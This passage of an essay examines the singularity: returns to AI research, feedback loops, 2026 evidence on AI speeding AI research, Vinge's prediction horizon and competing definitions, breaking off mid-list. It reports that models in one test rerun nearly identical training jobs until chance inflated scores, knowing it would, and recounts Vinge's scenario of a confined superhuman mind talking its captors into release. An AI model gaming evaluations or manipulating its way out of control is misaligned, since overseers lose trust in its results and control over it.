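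The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. In the version Yudkowsky quotes from Chalmers's 2012 reply to critics, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the series 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 grows without limit. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

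Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance. This is weak evidence for a rule that must hold at every level up to superintelligence, because the comparison covers only one gap within one species and Turing built on other people's work.

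Chalmers also distinguished an explosion of ability from an explosion of speed. He quoted a 1996 passage in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that machines thinking at human speed take over that research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, and the two years' worth after that takes six months. The infinite series adds up to four years. This explosion of speed doesn't require machines to have better ideas than human engineers would have had, given enough time.

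The speed version therefore needs a weaker assumption about minds but a stronger one about the physical world, since a chip factory does not go up faster just because its designers think faster. Speed alone might also be of limited use, as Vinge argued with his example of a dog's mind running at very high speed.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

The proportionality thesis covers the size of each improvement but not how long it takes. That time depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times output doubles when total research input doubles. For AI software, output doubles when the same performance takes half the computing power. Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought state that progress accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output.

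If AI running on a fixed stock of chips does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But if the return is r, each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. With r at 0.5, the next doubling needs four times the research and takes twice as long. With r at 2, it needs 1.41 times the research and takes 0.71 times as long.

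The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| Return (r) | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A return of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher return gives growth that would reach infinity on a definite date if nothing stopped it. That date comes after 41 months with a return of 2, but after more than nine years with a return of 1.2, so a return above 1 is not enough to make an explosion sudden. Even with a return below 1, AI would improve quickly for a while before slowing down if machines replaced human researchers and immediately worked much faster. Davidson and colleagues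 are willing to call that an intelligence explosion too.

The length of each cycle matters as much as the return. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not arrived late, output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor. He did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI.

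Yudkowsky leaned towards high returns, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. He called his summary of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about engineering, since natural selection and research teams search for improvements in very different ways.

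### Three feedback loops

Writing better software is only one way AI can improve AI. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops and estimate, for each, the main delay, how far it could go before reaching physical limits, and the chance that it would be strong enough to sustain accelerating progress by itself.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Possible gain in effective computing power | Chance of acceleration |
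|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | 10^13 times | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to make new chips in quantity | A further 10^6 times | About 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them, with robots | Years to build a factory | A further 10^5 times | About 80% |

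They expect automation to reach the software loop first, then chip design, and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect training data by recording their own staff. Chip designers often pass on specialized knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves less data to train on, and chip production needs advanced robots. The most sudden explosion would therefore come from software alone, if that is possible.

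The slowest loop has the simplest case for acceleration. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so the return is already 1. Any improvement in the robots raises the return further, unless scarce materials lower it. Davidson and colleagues think software and chip technology together have about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together about 90 per cent. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen over many years even if the software loop were too weak.

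These percentages are judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The evidence on software is especially uncertain, and is compatible with both a rapid stall and a rapid explosion. Davidson and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated returns of 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of software, but they prefer a figure of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from work by Davidson and Houlden. If the first doubling took a year, a return of 0.4 would make each doubling take almost three times as long as the last, while with a return of 3.6 all the doublings would fit into about two and a half years.

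### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against the argument, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is a surprising claim that needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly given reasons to expect growth to start, not to continue.

One of Thorstad's objections is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later one takes more work. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

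The objection can be true without settling the matter. The eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of output, which is also about what Davidson and colleagues report for computing power per dollar. Ideas became much harder to find, yet the return stayed far above 1. The return would be lower if it counted only researchers' thinking and left out their equipment, and it should fall as chips approach physical limits. The objection is much stronger for software, where the estimates fall on both sides of 1.

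Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in what machines can do. Performance at chess and Go, for instance, has risen by roughly the same amount each time computing power multiplied by a constant factor. Yudkowsky uses the term "intelligence fizzle" for a future in which this pattern prevails and millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one would. Davidson and colleagues accept the pattern and note that each major advance in AI has required an exponential increase in inputs, so advances will accelerate only if inputs grow faster than exponentially. In the loops they describe, a return above 1 would produce that growth. But faster advances matter less if the advances themselves stop being useful.

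Thorstad's objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. Like the almost fully automated economy that Aghion, Jones and Jones described, a research project can go only as fast as its slowest essential part allows. In AI research the likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments, because researchers must train models to test ideas. If labour and experiments count equally and only labour grows, each doubling of labour produces half as many doublings of output as doubling both would. A return of 1.5 on all inputs together would fall to 0.75, and software progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

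An intelligence explosion then depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second version assumed that useful experiments must grow with the size of the newest AI models. In that version, labour and computing power were complements, so a fixed stock of chips would hold research back however many AI researchers there were. Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which version is right.

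The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments reliably predict results in large models. If they do, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer of them. If only full-sized tests are informative, the chip loops limit the software loop. An explosion could still happen, but it would take years longer.

### How much AI research AI could do in 2026

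Recursive self-improvement requires AI that can do AI research. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this ability directly for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and told them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen the paper that introduced that method.

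On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. After adjusting for Sol's slower training and excluding gains outside the rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Newer models whose training data apparently included the human method did better but still fell short of it. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as having one. The test covered a single task, and the models had no human help.

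AI companies use models in their research, but researchers choose the problems and check the results. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday in OpenAI's research organization. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

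OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents succeeded without help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. The bottleneck objection predicts this kind of uneven progress. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and to limit further progress, and says that computing power may also become a tighter limit.

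AI agents are meanwhile taking on longer work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured time horizons for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate, in March 2025. But a time horizon does not measure research output, since an agent that can complete longer tasks with checkable answers may be no better at choosing which problems to work on.

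### Whether AI research is speeding up

The best evidence about the pace of research comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work there by a small team. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

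Scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

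Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the public evidence depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The index is also an imperfect measure of useful ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models for Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The top two models on Epoch's index are roughly tied there, but they scored 17 percentage points apart when people graded their work.

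The period that METR used for comparison may exaggerate the change. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index then began to rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so more than half of the comparison period came before it had one. Part of the later acceleration may therefore be a delayed effect of the new technique. METR itself lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

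The reasoning models also show that progress can double in pace without an explosion. The frontier of Epoch AI's index rose along a straight line, then shifted to a steeper one and stayed on it. When Epoch looked for acceleration on four measures of ability, it found it on three, and the best fit was again two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that software must improve two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from more computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must then increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settles on a speed-up of about ten times for Anthropic's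 researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a speed-up of about twelve times, surprisingly close to her estimate. Such reports deserve caution, because experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. METR (2026) has since found signs that newer models do speed programmers up, but the trial no longer gives reliable figures, partly because many programmers refuse to work without AI. *My picture of the present in AI* reasons from labour to overall progress in much the same way but estimates a gain of only about 1.2 times.

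If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in effective labour has only doubled the pace of progress. This can support either side, because bottlenecks are strong enough to absorb most of the gain, but AI improved enough to overcome them anyway. To double the pace again under the same assumptions, researchers would need to become at least four times as productive as they are now, and more as ideas get harder to find. Cotra thinks better models could deliver such gains quickly, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each round of acceleration causes the next, which is the claim in dispute.

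Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

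AI has therefore probably helped speed up progress, at least at Anthropic, although the size of the effect is uncertain. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising. If AI has given research a single large boost, scores should follow a steeper straight line through 2027. If the software loop has a return above 1, the line should bend upwards again without faster growth in computing power, and each further doubling of the pace should take less time than the last. One year of data at the higher pace is too little to distinguish between these two cases, and the tests may stop being useful before there is enough data, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of them.

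## A future that cannot be predicted

Vinge's second claim about superhuman minds was that our models of the future fail once such minds drive events. In 1993 he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This claim concerns what people can know, and it would matter even if machines improved slowly. The prediction horizon is the point past which people today cannot usefully foresee events because their models fail.

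People have never been good at predicting the distant future. In an email discussion titled *The Singularity*, Damien Sullivan (1998) observed that nobody in 1798 could predict how 1898 would turn out. Vinge, however, attributes the failure to the kind of mind in charge, regardless of the date. If he is right, prediction could fail very soon after superhuman machines appear.

### The novelist's problem

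Vinge came to the idea through writing fiction. The magazine editor John Campbell, whose 1932 story anticipated the intelligence explosion, supposedly told him he could not write about a superhuman mind. By 1993 Vinge thought science-fiction writers in general faced "an opaque wall across the future".

*Vinge law*, a short reference article, explains that an author cannot write a realistic character much more intelligent than the author, because knowing how the character would think requires the same intelligence. Vinge suggested keeping such minds out of sight, or showing them only after a catastrophe has reduced them to a human level. In his *Across Realtime*, a few people return from isolation outside time to find that everyone else has vanished. Inventions had been arriving within months, then within days, before the record stopped. The characters call the event the Singularity, which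 a passage on the Long Now Foundation's website defines as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

This is weaker evidence about forecasting than about fiction, because a novelist has to supply a character's thoughts, while a forecaster may only need to know the result. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) points out that writers have long tried to write superhuman characters. It adds that a dog may not understand reading but surely understands a good deal about the people it lives with.

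The comparison with a black hole also supports less than Vinge's wording suggests. Physicists cannot see inside a black hole, but they can measure its mass and spin and predict how its gravity will move nearby stars. Vinge later explained that he liked the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is necessary, which implies that some description is still possible.

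### Details, broad outcomes, or nothing at all

"The future is unpredictable" can mean any of these:

- **Details:** people cannot foresee which particular things superhuman minds will do or invent.
- **Broad outcomes:** people cannot foresee even the general result, such as whether the human race survives.
- **Nothing at all:** people have no grounds for thinking any physically possible future more likely than another.

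In the email discussion of July 1998, Dan Clemmensen took the most extreme view, writing that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence that the laws of physics allow. Hanson, the economist who divided history into modes of growth, replied that this seemed clearly false if taken literally. Eugene Leitl essentially agreed with Clemmensen, and thought that forecasts of 2098 made in 1998 were no better than forecasts made in 1898. Hanson answered that a forecaster could do better by assigning better probabilities, without having to rule anything out.

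Chess shows how far apart these claims are. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict all of them. The weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. In the Elo rating system, a player with an advantage of d points has an expected score per game of

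1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91 and 800 points gives 0.99. The wider the gap in ability, the more certain the result becomes, although the stronger player's moves are harder to guess.

The chess example therefore supports the claim that people cannot predict the details of what a superior mind will do, but refutes the claim that they can say nothing about it. It is less decisive about whether they can predict broad outcomes, because everyone knows Deep Blue's goal. If spectators did not know whether it was playing to win or to lose, they could infer from its strength only that it would probably achieve its goal. They also know all the rules of chess, whereas a superhuman mind might find possibilities in nature that nobody had suspected.

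Sullivan argued that any machine could be understood in principle. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, and so could follow the machine's reasoning step by step. In practice, this can take too long to be much help. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. Sullivan conceded that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time anyone reached it.

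### The 1998 discussion

The most thorough examination of Vinge's claim came in September 1998, when Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did so, and Vinge replied to each. An open debate followed on an email list of the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to exceed human limits. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprinted eight of the comments. The most frequent criticism was of Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas he was used to people doubting that machines could ever match human minds.

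Hanson denied that there was a sharp boundary beyond which people know nothing about the future. In July he argued that knowledge of the future improves gradually, so people in 1998 knew more about 2098 than their ancestors had in 1898. In September he wrote that the view ahead "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

Hanson also thought that some kinds of reasoning, such as natural selection and economics, would apply to minds of any sort. If many groups spread through space, natural selection implies that those that spread fastest will hold the frontier, whatever they think about. He offered a mathematical paper on this as a counterexample to the claim that nobody could derive such predictions. In the abstract of a June 1998 paper, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he explained economic growth by the supply of and demand for investment capital.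 Historical trends suggested a switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half.

Selection is a safer guide than economics. In Hanson's economic model, technology determines the demand for capital but human nature determines the supply, and a world of machine minds would lack human nature. Leitl made a similar objection when Hanson remarked that experts in banking know things relevant to banking after the singularity. He replied that their knowledge would be worthless if there were no banking by then. Leitl would rather have listened to a biologist who studied food webs, though he thought those forecasts would be totally unreliable too.

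Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, so someone could probably explain even a very unfamiliar mind to them. The comparison also ranks all minds on a single scale, a simplification that Chalmers adopted too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) notes that such a scale awkwardly places specialized AI below people even when it performs some tasks better than they do.

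Hal Finney argued that even creatures far less intelligent than people can have useful partial knowledge of them. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it flees from large animals, including people, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Its model of them is detailed enough for its needs. However, Finney's example can also support Vinge, because a butterfly cannot foresee insecticides or the ploughing of its meadow, which threaten it far more than nets do.

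The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, separated three claims that he thought Vinge combined: progress would become extremely fast, superintelligence would arrive, and the result would be unpredictable. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the future is impossible to get as well as missing at present. He expected to be able to predict several things:

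- A superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading outwards through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.
- A superintelligence would reshape the world to fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where events were heading.

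Bostrom's prediction about colonization needs the least information, since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. His prediction from values fills the gap that the chess case leaves, but only if people know the machine's goals. He thought they would know, because the machine's creators would choose its values and it would keep them unless the creators made a serious mistake. The prediction's reliability therefore depends on their ability to avoid such a mistake. Bostrom also accepted that people might know the goal without being able to work out how best to achieve it. For example, they might know that a superintelligence aimed to maximize pleasure but have no idea what a universe arranged for that purpose would look like.

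The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for limits that apply to every mind. Relativity appears to rule out signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore learn now some of what no future technology will do. Vinge had suggested that superhuman minds might reach any goal that people could state and objectively measure, and he admitted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future societies, which matter more to most people.

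### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge retreated to the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had no "killer argument" for it, and over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and draw on extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the rest of the mind, in which case people could imagine such a creature fairly well.

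Hanson mostly accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing. Most people would accept that the world might change beyond imagining over a billion years, but Vinge thought such change was likely within a few years of superhuman AI. Hanson found no analysis to support that speed. By the end of the debate, he had concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This milder claim is easier to defend than the original, but it is hard to test because Vinge gave no measure of how understandable progress is.

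### Unknowable, but wonderful or fatal

In his 1993 paper, Vinge predicts that the singularity will end the human era, perhaps through physical extinction, but that immortality will be achievable if everything goes well. If nothing can be known about what follows the singularity, he would have no grounds for these claims, and nobody else would have grounds for fear or hope, or even for considering extinction and immortality equally likely.

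The contradiction disappears if only the details are unknowable. Vinge's argument that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up has the same form as the chess case. He asked readers to imagine being confined by captors who think a million times more slowly. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the captors. Vinge was confident that over several years the prisoner would devise some "helpful advice" that led to release, but he did not say what the advice would be.

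"Wonderful or fatal" is itself a prediction about broad outcomes, because it rules out a future in which human life goes on much as before. Powerful minds could move the world far from its present state, but they might not want to. Nielsen compared people with bacteria. Both have some claim to be the dominant form of life, because they mostly occupy different niches. Superhuman machines might likewise want something that people do not use. Vinge accepted that people and superhuman minds might coexist in this way, which is hard to reconcile with a choice between paradise and extinction.

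Bostrom pointed out that, under the strong claim, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after it. Vinge did not act as though he believed this. He urged people in his paper to set good initial conditions, although he compared the task to nudging an avalanche, where the right push may not be clear. In 1998 he said that if takeoff is slow, speculating about superhuman minds is "a matter of life and death".

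### A horizon that moves

Comparing the singularity to a horizon can imply that it has a date to predict or that it has none, depending on which kind of horizon is meant. A black hole's event horizon is a definite boundary that someone falling towards it will cross. The horizon at sea moves with the observer, so a ship never reaches it.

Suppose that in 2026 people can usefully foresee the next twenty years, which puts the horizon in 2046. How the horizon then moves depends on how their foresight changes. The figures in this table are only illustrative.

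| Present year | Horizon if foresight stays at 20 years | Horizon if foresight shrinks by a year each year | Horizon if foresight halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2046 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 2036 | 2056 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 2046 | 2066 | 2046 (reached) | 2051 |
| 2056 | 2076 | Passed | 2058 |

The horizon, the date beyond which people cannot predict, stays fixed only if they lose a year of foresight every year. That would happen if a particular event, such as the arrival of superhuman minds, made everything after it unpredictable. If faster change merely makes forecasting harder, as in Leitl's "shrinking window of predictability", foresight might keep getting shorter without ever reaching zero. Vinge reported a sign of acceleration in 1993, when he wrote that radical ideas now seemed to take about eighteen months to spread instead of decades, though he added that he might just be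 losing his imagination as he got older. His observation fits a fixed horizon and a receding one equally well.

People may also reach the horizon at different times. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator in 1998, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought that most people had already passed theirs, since nobody had an adequate model of how modern civilization develops. In a message that den Otter (1998) quoted, Michael Lorrey argued that technology would also amplify human intelligence, so people would see further as they advanced and the singularity would always lie in the future.

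Lorrey's argument holds only for people whose own minds improve. If machines advance and people stay as they are, the horizon does not recede. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon instead of a singularity, but he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. He compared it to an embryo growing into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but Vinge did not think "horizon" adequately described that growth.

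## The definitions compared

In 1998, Vinge and his critics found that they often meant different things by "singularity". That September, Hanson complained that lots of people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Several writers have since tried either to separate the meanings or to find what they share.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a short 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky divided singularity discussions into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim. He calls the prediction horizon the "event horizon."

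| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they have already seen will underestimate the future | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the present | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable |
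| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows before progress reaches physical limits |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should depart from the old curve once machines do the research. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict with each other in their strong forms, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. If the future after superhuman minds is absolutely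 unpredictable, nobody can predict that those minds will become far more intelligent.

These conflicts all concern what happens after machines surpass people. A forecaster could use a smooth curve to date that event, expect an intelligence explosion to follow, and decline to predict anything further. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based his dates on computer hardware. The objection applies more strongly to Kurzweil, because he expects human-level AI by 2029 but extends his curve to 2045.

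Yudkowsky also held that a definition is not a thesis, because a thesis needs premises and a conclusion. An old Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. He asked what would follow if such a time came, and found no answer in the definition.

Some writers can be hard to assign to one school. Yudkowsky put Vinge in the event-horizon school, but Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, thinks Vinge belongs equally in the intelligence-explosion school. The milder claim Vinge settled on in 1998 does not include speed or feedback, so it comes closest to Yudkowsky's core claim for the event-horizon school.

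### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature in 2010. In plain words, they are:

1. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
2. Self-improving technology: better technology makes it quicker to develop better technology still.
3. Intelligence explosion: more intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
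4. Emergence of superintelligence: minds far beyond the human level come into existence, at whatever speed.
5. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee.
6. Phase transition: life or society moves to a new form of organization, for example when machines or enhanced people succeed humanity.
7. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings bigger rewards but also instability, which ends in a crisis.
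8. Inflection point: growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
9. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time.

Like Yudkowsky, Sandberg thought the main groups of definitions were accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. He found few people, if any, who considered infinite progress plausible.

Two less familiar definitions treat the singularity as a phase transition or an inflection point. A phase transition need not involve fast growth. Its biological model is the point at which single cells combined into larger organisms, with a new level of control over the parts. An inflection point is almost the opposite of accelerating change, since it marks the end of acceleration. By this definition, physics may already have had its singularity, because David LePoire fitted logistic curves to the history of physics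 and put the midpoint at 1925.

A model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues gives a mathematical version of the complexity disaster. They found that measures of wealth and innovation rise with a city's population raised to a power β greater than 1, so larger cities produce more per person. With enough resources, the model city would reach infinite size in a finite time. Resources run out first, and the city collapses unless an innovation removes the limit in time and starts a new cycle of growth. The time available for each innovation is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size when the cycle begins. If β is 1.15, for example, a city ten times as large has about 30 per cent less time.

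### Eden's common definition

Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), looked for what all the accounts share and settled on two features. The first is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity such as computing power per dollar. The second is discontinuity, a turning point in human history. They counted a piece of writing as being about a singularity hypothesis if and only if it included both. This began as a test of what belonged in their book, so it does not imply that any such hypothesis is true.

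In a 2016 sequel, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden added superintelligence as a third feature, explaining that the earlier version had taken it for granted. He also divided singularity hypotheses into two very different scenarios, one in which machines surpass people and one in which people use technology to surpass their present selves. He blamed "endless confusion" on writers' failure to say which one they meant.

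Discontinuity is the weakest part of the definition. Eden allows it to last from a few hours to several decades, and a change spread over decades is not a discontinuity in the mathematical sense. Whether such a change is a turning point depends on the scale of comparison, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred. The physicist Eric Chaisson, who contributed to the 2012 book, accepts that change is accelerating and expects superintelligence, but argues that on a cosmic scale this step is no more important than earlier increases in complexity.

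Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* uses the 2012 definition in a form that is easier to test, because a hypothesis must name a quantity, which others can then at least measure. It must also claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

### The main meanings side by side

The table adds the finite-time singularity, which is more precise than Sandberg's "infinite progress", and leaves out the meanings that largely overlap with others.

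| Meaning | What changes | How one would observe it | Does it have a date? | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | The pace of technological progress | Costs, speeds or output keep to a smooth, rising curve | Only if someone chooses a threshold | No |
| Finite-time singularity | The size of some quantity, such as output | Each doubling takes less time than the last, as the equation requires | Yes, the equation gives one | No |
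| Intelligence explosion | The ability of minds that design better minds | Ability rises faster and faster without a matching rise in human effort | Roughly, once it has begun | In Good's version, yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Which minds are the most capable | A mind far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work | Roughly, when it passes the threshold | No, enhanced people would qualify |
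| Prediction horizon | How much people can foresee | Careful forecasts stop doing better than guesses | Only if a particular event causes it | No, but superhuman minds are the usual cause |
| Phase transition | How life or society is organized | A new kind of being or institution takes control | Usually only in hindsight | No |
| Inflection point | The direction in which the pace is changing | Yearly gains reach a peak and then shrink | Yes, but only in hindsight | No |

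The prediction horizon could take up two rows, because *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* distinguishes a fixed horizon from a moving one.

Only Good's definition, the intelligence explosion, requires AI. Under the other definitions, AI is a likely cause of a singularity but not part of what the word means. Two people who expect the same progress in AI can therefore disagree about whether a singularity is coming.

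### Four imagined worlds

If the meanings all described one event, any world that contained a singularity in one sense would contain it in the others. These four worlds test that:

- In the slow world, machine ability rises by the same amount every year and becomes superintelligent over fifty years.
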